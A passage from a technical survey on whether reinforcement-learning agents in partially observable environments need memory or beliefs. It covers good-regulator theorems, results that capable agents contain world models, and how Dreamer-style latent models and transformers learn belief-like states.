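Memory also doesn't help when an observation could come from several states but the same action is best in all of them. In the earlier corridor of four squares, three look identical and the third from the west is the goal. An agent on a blank square should go east from the first two squares and west from the last, so memory helps it. If the goal were at the east end instead, the agent still couldn't tell which blank square it was on, but it wouldn't need to know because going east would be right from all of them.

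Even then, memory would help the agent predict. After several moves east, it is more likely to be next to the goal than it was at the start, so a forecast that ignores those moves will be less accurate. A world model has to predict, so it can need memory even in an environment where the agent could act well without any.

The presence of hidden information is thus a poor guide to whether memory will help with a task. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* proposes measuring this by giving similar agents more or less information and comparing their results. In its version of the game Battleship, the first agent sees only whether its last shot hit, not where it has fired. A second sees a grid of all its hits and misses, which contains everything a perfect memory could supply. A third sees where the ships are. The gap between the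 first two agents' results shows how much memory could help. The third agent's lead over the second comes from information that no memory could provide.

When a network with memory outperforms one without it on a benchmark, that alone doesn't show that the task requires memory, because the networks differ in other ways too. On several tasks in which a simulated body must learn to walk, the same paper found that recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each step, did better with some of the body's measurements hidden than memoryless networks did with all of them visible. The recurrent networks had less information about the state, so something other than recovering hidden information must have helped them.

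### Memory outside the agent

A shopper with a written list can buy the right things without remembering them. Artificial agents can also store information in their surroundings, which looks like an objection to the claim that memory is necessary.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent with a memoryless policy a few external bits, which it could observe along with its surroundings and set or clear by its actions. In one of their tasks, a cart must drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, so on the road between the two points it cannot tell from its surroundings which way to go. One bit is enough to solve this problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point, drives right while the bit is set, clears it at the loading point, and then drives left. Peshkin and colleagues argue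 that with enough such bits, the best memoryless policy for the agent makes the whole system of agent and bits behave optimally. In their experiments, two learning methods mostly found the shortest route on this task, but only one of them did well when a second loading point carried a penalty.

Those bits were provided as memory, but Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, ask whether ordinary surroundings can serve the same purpose. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that the agent saw some other particular thing earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw the page unfolded. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation.

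In the experiments, agents moved through a 13 by 13 grid with a hidden goal and chose each action from the current view alone. When the shortest path to the goal was drawn on the floor, an agent with 16 learnable weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, each agent left a trail that slowly faded. The trail also improved results at nearly all network sizes, but the evidence that it could make up for a smaller network was statistically significant at only one size, 256 weights per action. The agents received no reward for leaving or following a trail.

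The drawn path is weak evidence about memory. The experimenters put it there, and it shows an agent where the goal is, so it is more like a signpost than a record of anything the agent did. The measure is also indirect, because learnable weights store what an agent has picked up over its whole training, and an agent with many of them could still be unable to recall its last move. The fading trail is better evidence because the agent's own past actions produced it. Martin and colleagues compare it to the trails of slime moulds, which some philosophers already count as external memory.

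Whether such cases refute the need for memory depends on whether the cart's bit counts as part of the agent. If it does, the agent has one bit of memory. If the bit is part of the world, the agent can observe what it previously had to remember, so the observation reveals the state. Either way, the cart's direction halfway along the road must depend on its past. To do the task, it has to go right if it was last at the unloading point and left if it was last at the loading point.

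Kim's "necessity" amounts to that dependence, which holds only where aliasing would make the agent perform worse. If two histories end in the same observation and no single action is best after both, an agent must act differently after each to perform as well as possible. It can do so with a recurrent network, a window of recent observations, a clock, a written note or a trail on the floor, none of which has to contain a probability. The argument so far rests on particular examples, whereas *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives the need for memory from good average performance across a range of prediction tasks.

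## Does good performance force an agent to carry a belief?

The agents in the previous examples needed to remember very little. One bit was enough to choose the cart's direction, and one past observation was enough in the small maze. But each agent had a single task, and an agent that must do well at many tasks may need to remember more. Several theorems show what an agent must contain, given how well it performs across a range of tasks.

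### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady while its surroundings change, as a thermostat does with temperature. If the title were right, every competent controller would contain a model of what it controls.

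They proved a much narrower result. Their regulator observes the exact state of the system, and it counts as good if it keeps the outcome's variation, measured by entropy, as low as possible. They show that a good regulator that also avoids needless randomness always takes the same action in the same state. They call it a model because its action is a function of the state.

John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that, by this standard, a regulator that merely copies the state to its output counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a regulator that takes the same action in every state would count too. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a heating system that kept a house at freezing point all year would score perfectly.

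Wentworth repairs part of the theorem by letting the agent see only imperfect evidence and maximise expected reward. If such an agent does not vary its behaviour needlessly, its action is a function of its belief. This shows only that the agent behaves as if it works out a belief first, since it might reach the same action some other way.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. Because the observer supplies the interpretation, the result holds even for the simple agents, common in artificial life research, that seem to regulate without any internal model.

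These results are less useful to control engineers. In a discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), a critic objected that the theorem doesn't cover any of control theory, even controllers that do use models, and asked for a practical example. The author replied that it was a toy model, meant for studying the foundations of agency rather than making better thermostats. The author thus conceded the point about engineering, but left open whether a more demanding kind of competence would require a real model.

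### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many goals, some of which take many steps. They assume that it sees the state. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed and infer what it has learned from the one it picks.

Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. An agent presses a red or blue button, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. When k is 6, blue is better and succeeds 65% of the time. When k is 7, red is better and succeeds 62% of the time. Someone who sees only which button a perfect agent presses for each k can conclude that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

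The general theorem covers agents that are less than perfect. Let n be the longest chain of subgoals the agent can handle, and suppose that on every goal up to that length its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition in the environment to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, chains of 51 subgoals give an estimate of P with an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent would need chains of 101 for the same accuracy. The result depends on long goals, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal even if its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities.

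They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Good performance on average may therefore be enough, at least in small environments.

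The recovered model is an estimate of T, the rule by which the environment changes, rather than a belief about the present state, which this agent can see. Richens and colleagues say they do not know what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and to agents that cannot see the state. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the red and blue buttons always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

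His result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because Cifuentes still defines the goals by the true states, so the door must actually open more than k times, whether or not the agent can tell. There is also no deadline or discounting, so after pressing a button, the agent can move at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times. Only the choice of button requires any knowledge, and the agent may succeed without ever knowing that it has.

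Cifuentes acknowledges this oddity and notes that if the goals concerned observations instead, an agent for which all states looked alike could be optimal without its choices revealing the transition probabilities. He adds that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent must use memory to keep track of anything, because the optimal agent in his proof ignores everything it observes after its first action. It shows only that the agent must contain a fixed fact about the environment.

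Goyal and Yadav address the question more directly in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment can restart, so an experimenter can recreate a history and query the agent about it repeatedly. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of its future observations.

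### Bets on future observations

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi derives a requirement on an agent's memory. He uses tests like those in predictive state representations, such as listening once in the tiger problem and hearing a growl from the left.

Each test becomes a bet in which the agent reports whether it expects the test to succeed, then carries out the prescribed actions, and wins if its report was right. The report does not affect the environment.

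Let p be the probability that the test succeeds given the agent's history, and let m = |p − 1/2| be the margin, the distance of that probability from a coin toss. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m, so a wrong bet lowers the chance of winning by 2m. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable chance of winning. If w is the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet, then

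regret = w × 2m / (1/2 + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

After one growl from the left, for example, the next growl will come from the left with probability 0.745. Betting against it wins with probability 0.255, so the wrong bet loses about 66% of the best achievable chance of winning. When p is 0.5, the two bets are equally good, so the agent can't have any regret.

If the margin is at least κ, a wrong bet has a regret of at least c(κ) = 4κ/(1 + 2κ). An agent with low average regret can therefore rarely be wrong about bets with a large margin. For example, if its average regret is 0.05 and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.4, it can be wrong on at most about 11% of that half.

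Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a test succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + κ after the first and at most 1/2 − κ after the second. The agent should bet on success after the first and on failure after the second. If its memory is the same after both, it must bet on success with the same probability x each time. It is then wrong with probability 1 − x after the first history and x after the second, an average of 1/2 for any x. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(κ)/2.

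An evaluation would contain many pairs of histories and many tests. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen pair and test are of this troublesome kind, meaning that the agent's memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets of margin at least κ. Then

average regret ≥ q · c(κ) / 2.

With κ = 0.4, the test succeeds at least 90% of the time after one history and at most 10% after the other, and c(0.4) = 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.889. With q = 0.2, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.889/2 ≈ 0.089. An agent with lower regret must merge such histories less often. If its average regret is 0.02, q can be at most 0.045.

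The margin makes a large difference to the bound:

| Margin κ | Chance of winning with the better bet | Cost of a wrong bet, c(κ) | Least average regret if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.089 |

The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is optimal, avoids random choices or computes probabilities. It applies to any memory, whether a neural network's internal state or a window of past observations. Regret is a fair standard here because Nayebi compares the agent with the best bet available to someone who knows the whole history, so an agent with a perfect memory could have no regret.

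The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. The agent's whole task is to predict, so unsurprisingly it must remember what its predictions depend on. The theorem quantifies the regret that forgetting causes. But q can be tiny if few of the tests depend on a given distinction. If two histories need opposite bets on only one test in a hundred, even an agent whose memory always merges them need not have an average regret above 0.005, because c(κ) is always below 1. Nayebi also has to require that each answer is often clearly right, because otherwise an agent that always bet on success could do well without remembering anything.

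Good prediction and good control can also require different memory. In the earlier two-state example, the agent's observation never changes, so no test on observations alone can distinguish one history from another. The theorem therefore requires no memory, although remembering the last action gained the agent up to 18 points. The theorem covers such cases only if rewards count as observations. Conversely, passing a test can require remembering details that don't matter for acting well.

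### What bets reveal about probabilities

Nayebi also proves that an observer cannot, in general, work out the agent's probabilities from its bets. In an environment much like the one in his proof, a screen starts blank and then shows either zeros forever or ones forever, whatever the agent does. The chance of zeros is 0.6 in one version and 0.9 in another.

In both versions, the agent should bet that a test will succeed if a run of zeros would satisfy it, and bet against it otherwise. It can win as often as possible by remembering only that zeros are more likely than ones. The agent can therefore make the best bet every time without distinguishing a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

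More varied bets do force an agent to carry a belief. Suppose the agent can choose between winning if the test succeeds and winning a lottery with a known chance λ. It should choose the test whenever the test's chance of success, p, is greater than λ. With ten lotteries, whose chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent prefers the test to six of them if p is 0.6 and to nine if p is 0.9. The share of lotteries it turns down is therefore an estimate of p.

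For K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of this estimate is at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the bound is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the bound to 0.0225 and the typical error to 0.15. With only one lottery, at λ = 0.5, the choice shows only whether p is above or below one half, as the original bet did. If each new action and observation also changes the predictions for a suitable set of tests by a linear rule, bets of this kind can reveal that rule as well.

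These bets also let us measure how much an agent loses by merging histories after which the same simple bets are best. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after a history where p is 0.6 and one where it is 0.9. The agent must use one cutoff for both, and the best is 0.75. It then chooses wrongly when the lottery's chance of winning is between 0.6 and 0.75 after the first history, or between 0.75 and 0.9 after the second. With many evenly spaced lotteries, this lowers its average chance of winning by about 0.011. The loss is small because the agent makes mistakes only when the two options are almost equally good.

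### When the same place calls for different actions

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) replaces bets with ordinary tasks in which the agent acts to earn rewards. The agent sees its surroundings but doesn't know which of several domains it is in. A domain is a fixed set of rules for how actions change the world, so the hidden fact never changes.

The argument uses a bottleneck, which is a visible state that an agent must pass through to do well in either of two domains. At this state, every action that is good in one domain is bad in the other. If the agent's memory there did not depend on the domain, the agent would choose its actions with the same probabilities in both domains, so it would do badly in at least one.

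To state the result, let ε be the most that the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible in either domain. Let ρ be the least probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the bottleneck, t the number of steps it takes to get there, and g the loss from choosing a bad action once there. After discounting, a bad action costs γ^t g. Since the total loss is at most ε, the agent chooses a bad action at the bottleneck with probability at most

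η = ε / (ρ γ^t g).

The agent must therefore choose the good actions of the first domain with probability at least 1 − η₁ in that domain, and with probability at most η₂ in the second. Only memory can cause this difference. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the two distributions of memory at the bottleneck are at least 1 − η₁ − η₂ apart in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

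For example, suppose ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.5, and the agent reaches the bottleneck after 10 steps in both domains. Then η is about 0.12 in each, and the distance is at least 0.75. Someone who saw only the agent's memory and started with even odds could identify the domain correctly at least 88% of the time. If the bottleneck came after 100 steps, discounting would weaken the bound to 0.39. If the agent were allowed to fall short by more than about 0.2 with the bottleneck at 10 steps, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

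Yamin and colleagues built a small grid world called ForkWorld to illustrate the theorem. A corridor of four squares ends at a fork, where one arm runs three squares up and the other three squares down. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped and the agent isn't told. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end within 50 steps and nothing for reaching the wrong one, and it loses 0.01 for each step.

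The researchers trained six kinds of agent, each eight times from different random starts, for 5,000 episodes. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. They also trained a small network to predict the agent's next square from that activity and the agent's chosen action, and compared the network's predictions with always guessing the most common one.

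| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of reading the domain on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next square (error from guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Window of three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent network, observations only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent network, observations and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
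| No memory, but told the domain | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

Agents with memory clearly did better, but the success rates make memory look more valuable than it is. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always pressing "up" when the goal is up and "down" when it is down. The trained agent without memory reached only 0.19 because it often hovered around the fork until time ran out. Training also limited the recurrent networks, since one reached only 0.78 even when told the domain. With eight runs per agent, the differences among agents with memory are too uncertain to rank them.

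The first visit to the fork is a harder problem for the theorem. Nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped, and on that visit the probe's accuracy was 0.48 for every agent tested, no better than chance. Memory at that moment cannot depend on the domain, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. By the theorem's bound, no agent that has to discover the domain for itself can then be near-optimal in both. This is because Yamin and colleagues measure ε against the best an agent could do in each domain separately, and that agent would take the correct arm at once, as if it had been told which domain it was in.

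The probe succeeded only after an agent had tried an arm and returned to the fork, which an agent that knew the domain would never need to do. ForkWorld is therefore good evidence that trained agents remember what they learn from a failed attempt, but it doesn't test the theorem as stated. A fairer test would put a clue in the corridor, such as a sign that shows how the controls work. An agent could then be near-optimal in both domains, but only if it still remembered the sign when it reached the fork.

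Yamin and colleagues' second theorem concerns predicting next states. If memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of goals that depend only on the next state, one can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from it. The experiment is broadly consistent with this, since the network predicted the next square better than guessing for every agent that had memory or knew the domain. But the theorem applies only if memory already contains accurate values for these extra goals, and doing well at the original task doesn't guarantee that.

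### How much of the belief is forced

To perform well, an agent must distinguish between histories when the difference matters for its tasks. More exactly, its regret limits how often it can merge such histories, and merging them adds little regret when the margins are small or the relevant tasks are rare. An agent can also have low average regret and still fail completely on some tasks. With an average regret of 0.05, it could lose every bet that depends on one particular memory, if those bets made up no more than 5% of its evaluation.

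None of this forces the agent to store a probability for each hidden state. The agent watching the screen could bet perfectly without distinguishing 0.6 from 0.9. No task based on observations and rewards could require it to tell the orange tiger from the white one. The theorems require memory to contain certain distinctions but don't forbid others, so an agent that kept a complete log of its history would satisfy all of them.

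Wentworth gives conditions under which an agent must store the whole belief. The agent receives some evidence, stores a summary of it, and later receives further information that also determines which of many games it must play. It must play every game optimally, and its summary must contain as little information as possible. The games must be varied enough that any two different beliefs require different play in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the summary must contain exactly the same information as the belief, though it may encode it differently.

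Each condition is needed. If storage were unrestricted, the agent could keep the raw evidence. If the games were less varied, it could merge beliefs that never required different play. Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion for his simple bets. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, then their memories must be the same up to recoding. But these memories record only whether each bet is clearly good, clearly bad or too close to call, so they can be much coarser than a belief.

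The choices between a test and a lottery come closer to Wentworth's condition, because for any two different values of p there is some lottery whose chance lies between them. An agent that had to choose perfectly would need to remember p exactly. But real agents aren't perfect, and merging two histories lowers the average chance of winning in proportion to the square of the difference between their probabilities. Merging 0.6 with 0.9 lowers it by about 0.011, while merging 0.6 with 0.7 lowers it by only about 0.001. An agent with a small amount of regret can therefore remember its predictions approximately, but the less regret it has, the more precise they must be.

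## How is a latent state trained to act as a belief?

The belief filter and a recurrent network turn the same kinds of input into a new summary:

b_t = f(b_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

z_t = g(z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t).

The exact belief update f follows from Bayes' rule and the true T and O. The learned update g has to be found by training, usually on data that do not contain the hidden state. This is possible because the model can be trained to predict observations and rewards instead. A recurrent summary is an information state if it predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does, for any action the agent takes next.

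The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome, measured in nats. Its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. In the tiger problem, after one growl from the left, the next comes from the left with probability 0.745. A network whose latent state retains the side of the first growl can predict this probability, for an average loss of 0.568 nats, while a network without that information can do no better than predict 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, so it favours retaining the information.

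The argument is exact only at the minimum of the loss. Reaching it requires a large enough network and data that cover what each action does in each kind of situation. Training must also be able to connect a clue with its consequences. PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, learns from chunks of 50 consecutive steps. If the corridor between the code and the keypad in the earlier example were 60 steps long, the two would never appear in the same chunk, so no prediction error could train the network to remember the code.

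### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet controls simulated bodies using only camera images. Its world model is called a recurrent state-space model, and its successors kept the design up to DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The latent state has two parts, z_t = (d_t, c_t). The network computes the deterministic part, d_t, directly. For the code, c_t, it computes a probability distribution and then draws a sample. Each time step has four stages:

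1. The network updates the deterministic part from the last latent state and action: d_t = f(d_{t−1}, c_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. Before the observation arrives, it guesses the new code with a distribution p(c_t | d_t), called the prior.
3. An encoder uses the observation to correct the guess. The corrected distribution, q(c_t | d_t, o_t), is called the posterior, and the network draws c_t from it.
4. Further networks reconstruct the observation and predict the reward from d_t and c_t.

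The first two stages correspond to the filter's prediction step, and the third to its correction step. The filter computes the correction with Bayes' rule, while the encoder has to learn it. When the agent imagines the future, it has no observation to correct with, so the model skips the third stage and continues from a state sampled from its prediction. DreamerV3 learns its policy entirely from these imagined runs, each 16 steps long.

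### How the loss shapes the code

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the observations. Calculating that probability would mean adding up every possible sequence of codes, so PlaNet instead minimises an upper limit on the log loss, known as the variational loss. For one step it is

−ln p(o_t | d_t, c_t) − ln p(r_t | d_t, c_t) + KL[q(c_t | d_t, o_t) ‖ p(c_t | d_t)],

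averaged over codes drawn from q. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the observation and the second a poor prediction of the reward. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero if the observation changed nothing.

The tiger problem shows what these terms do together. Suppose the code is the tiger's side, the prior already gives the left a probability of 0.85, and a second growl comes from the left. The encoder could respond in several ways:

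| Probability of "left" in the posterior | Reconstruction loss | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (ignores the growl) | 0.423 | 0 | 0.423 |
| 0.97 (Bayes' rule) | 0.215 | 0.079 | 0.294 |
| 0.99 (overreacts) | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.304 |

The total is lowest at the answer that Bayes' rule gives, where it equals −ln 0.745, the log loss of an exact filter. An encoder can therefore learn to update beliefs correctly without being given a formula, at least for a single step.

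The divergence also encourages memory. If d_t had lost the first growl, the prior would be 0.5, and even a perfect encoder would have a total loss of 0.693 here. The model can reduce the divergence by remembering more in d_t, which improves the prior. It can also do so by leaving details out of the code, but the reconstruction term limits this. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, reconstruction forces all the information about an observation through the model's latent state.

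DreamerV3 includes the divergence between the posterior and the prior twice in its loss. One term trains only the prior, with weight 1, and the other trains only the posterior, with weight 0.1, so the prior adapts more than the posterior does. Neither term has any effect when the divergence is below 1 nat, which prevents the model from settling on latent states that are easy to predict because they contain no information.

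This cut-off would matter in a very simple world. A growl from one of two sides carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, which is below the cut-off. DreamerV3 could therefore store each growl in its code without penalty, and minimizing the divergence would not train it to predict the next one. Only the reward term could train it to count growls. Camera images usually contain far more than a nat of new information, so the cut-off should matter less for them.

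### Which part is the belief?

In PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues call the encoder's output an approximate belief over the current hidden state. This matches the tiger example, where q gives a probability for each side. A single code drawn from q is not a belief. If q gives "left" a probability of 0.85, the code is "left" 85% of the time and "right" otherwise. An agent that acted on the code alone could not distinguish 0.85 from 0.97, and would open a door after one growl. In *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues make the same objection to state-space models used as filters, which provide single samples rather than a full belief.

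Even q is a belief conditioned on only one sampled past, because it depends on d_t, which the network computed from the codes it drew earlier. If the network processed the same history again, it could draw different codes and arrive at a different q. Accounting for all the possible pasts would require averaging q over many such runs.

The policy also receives d_t, which could hold the growl count and so determine the belief without containing any probabilities. But d_t gets information about observations only through the random draw. PlaNet was designed this way because the network could otherwise copy its input straight to the reconstruction. If the draw records the wrong side for one growl in ten, the accuracy of the record falls from 85% to 78%, and two recorded growls from the left justify a belief of only 0.93 instead of 0.97. The network can make its draws more reliable, but this may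 increase the divergence, which training penalizes.

In PlaNet's experiments on six control tasks, the agent did worse without the deterministic part and did not learn at all without the random one. Hafner and colleagues note that a purely random model could in principle learn to remember by reducing its noise to zero, but that training may not find this solution. They are less sure why the random part matters so much. It may represent uncertainty about each episode's starting position, or its noise may just make the agent's plans more robust, so the experiments don't show that the code is a belief.

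One of PlaNet's tasks is to swing up a pole on a cart that can leave the camera's view. PlaNet scored 821, and the same planning method scored 850 when it used the true simulator. PlaNet would be very unlikely to score this close if it lost track of the cart whenever the cart was out of view.

The form of the distribution also limits which beliefs the code can represent. PlaNet's code has 30 numbers, each with its own bell curve and independent of the others once d_t is fixed. One bell curve cannot describe a robot that is on either the fourth floor or the seventh without also covering the floors between. DreamerV2 replaced the bell curves with categorical distributions, which assign probabilities to separate options and so can put half the probability on each floor. But these distributions are still independent of one another. If the robot is equally likely to be in a kitchen on the fourth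 floor or an office on the seventh, separate distributions for room and floor would give a quarter of the probability to a kitchen on the seventh. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each categorical distribution to keep training stable, so its code, unlike an exact filter, can never completely rule out an option.

### The conditioning gap

The variational loss matches the log loss for a whole sequence only if q is the probability of the code given all the observations, including later ones. A later growl is evidence about where the tiger was all along. An agent has to act before it hears that growl, so PlaNet and DreamerV3 give the encoder only past and present observations. Training sequences with the same past and present but different futures must then share one q. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential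 Latent-Variable Models*, show that the best shared q is generally not the filter's belief. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the conditioning gap.

Suppose the code is again the tiger's side. The encoder receives one growl from the left, and the training sequence contains a second growl that the encoder does not receive. With probability 0.745 the second growl also comes from the left, and the probability of "left" given both is 0.97. Otherwise it is 0.5. The filter's belief is the average of the two:

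0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The variational loss favours a geometric average instead. It multiplies the two possible distributions together, each raised to the power of its own probability, and rescales the result:

q(left) ∝ 0.97^0.745 × 0.5^0.255

q(right) ∝ 0.03^0.745 × 0.5^0.255.

This gives "left" a probability of 0.93. If an agent on its last move used this as its belief, it would open the right-hand door, for an expected reward of −6.5. It should listen instead, for a reward of −1. If the sequence contained five later growls, q(left) would be 0.997, even though the agent has heard only one. In a product, an option that is very unlikely under one possible future loses most of its probability, even if it is quite likely under another.

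A larger network would not help, because 0.93 already minimizes the loss. The rest of the model also adapts to the distorted codes, so its predictions can suffer too. Bayer and colleagues tested this on drone flights, traffic speeds and images of handwritten digits fed to the model row by row. On the digits, letting the encoder use the whole sequence raised a lower bound on the log probability from −99.0 to −88.5. The traffic model whose encoder had no access to future observations made predictions that were too narrow, much like the overconfident 0.93. For the drone and traffic forecasts, the researchers inferred the current state with a separate particle filter, so the differences came from the learned models and not from the encoders.

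It is less clear how much the gap harms agents like Dreamer. Bayer and colleagues list PlaNet among the affected models, but they also note that the gap disappears when the previous latent state fully determines the next one, or when the current observation reveals the latent state. They suspect that the first case is common in the simulated environments researchers use to test agents.

The recurrent state-space model can also create the second case for itself. The encoder receives each growl in full, so if the code records only the current growl, later growls add no information about the code, and d_t can count them. The code's distribution would then no longer be a belief about the tiger, and one would have to look for that belief in d_t. The models in the experiments had no deterministic part, so they could not separate recording from counting in this way.

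### Particles and distant predictions

A model can keep several samples instead of one. *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Igl et al., 2018) represents the belief as a collection of particles, each a possible latent state with a weight. In a particle filter, the model predicts each particle's next state, then raises the weights of particles that made the new observation likely and lowers the rest. Six particles on the fourth floor and four on the seventh could represent the robot's uncertainty without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape. However, the model must process every particle at every step, and a small collection can lose unlikely possibilities. Ten particles drawn at random have a 20% chance of missing a possibility whose probability is 0.15.

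Other methods change what the summary has to predict. In theory, perfect predictions one step ahead are enough, because a model can chain them together. But Hafner and colleagues note that when capacity is limited, the model that best predicts one step ahead may not be the one that best predicts many steps ahead. In a corridor of 100 steps, only the last prediction before the keypad depends on the code, so forgetting it adds little to the average loss. If the model had to predict everything up to 50 steps ahead, it would need the code for predictions made throughout the second half of the corridor.

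Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, train a recurrent summary to distinguish the observation that followed a given series of actions from decoys. Gregor and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*, train a summary to predict the latent state at a later time without going through the steps in between. Both methods strengthen the training signal for retaining a clue that matters only later, but only if it matters within the range of the predictions.

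### From Dreamer to transformers

DreamerV3 worked with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Researchers have since replaced most parts of its world model. Murphy lists versions that replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which can access any earlier input directly, and others that predict future latent states instead of reconstructing images. R2-Dreamer, one of three variants in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), matches the latent state to the encoder's representation of the image instead of reconstructing every pixel. The paper keeps DreamerV3's two divergence terms, including the cut-off at 1 nat.

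*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which departs further from the original. One network compresses each video frame, and a transformer predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The transformer starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in four passes, so different noise can produce different futures. The model learned mostly from videos without recorded actions and needed only a small amount of video with them. The agent then learned, from recorded play alone, to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

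Dreamer 4 has no separate distribution over the current hidden state and no recurrent summary that replaces the earlier frames. Its transformer can attend to any frame still in its window, so it may extract information only when a prediction requires it. In the corridor, a transformer could make no use of the code for 99 steps and then retrieve it from the earlier frame at the keypad. It would predict perfectly even if its latent state halfway down the corridor did not contain the code.

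Hu and colleagues (2025) designed the Belief State Transformer to prevent this. As Teoh and colleagues describe it, one transformer summarises the beginning of a sequence and another summarises the end. The model must use both summaries to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. It can build any possible future backwards, one token at a time, by starting with an empty ending, and its only information about the past is the summary of the beginning. That summary must therefore contain everything relevant to the future.

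The method takes a lot of computation because even a sequence of 256 tokens has more than 32,000 possible pairs of beginning and end. In a test with language models, the method trained at 0.89 steps per second using only a tenth of the pairs, compared with 3.09 for an ordinary transformer.

### Predicting the next latent state

Teoh and colleagues get a similar guarantee at much lower cost. They keep the ordinary transformer and add a small network that must predict its next latent state, z_{t+1}, from the current one and the next token. By the theorem described earlier, z_t predicts the whole future as well as the history does if two conditions hold:

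p(x_{t+1} | z_t) = P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

p(z_{t+1} | z_t, x_{t+1}) = P(z_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_{t+1}),

where x_t is the token at time t. For the transformer in the corridor, a blank latent state would break the second condition one step before the keypad, just as it broke the self-prediction condition for an information state.

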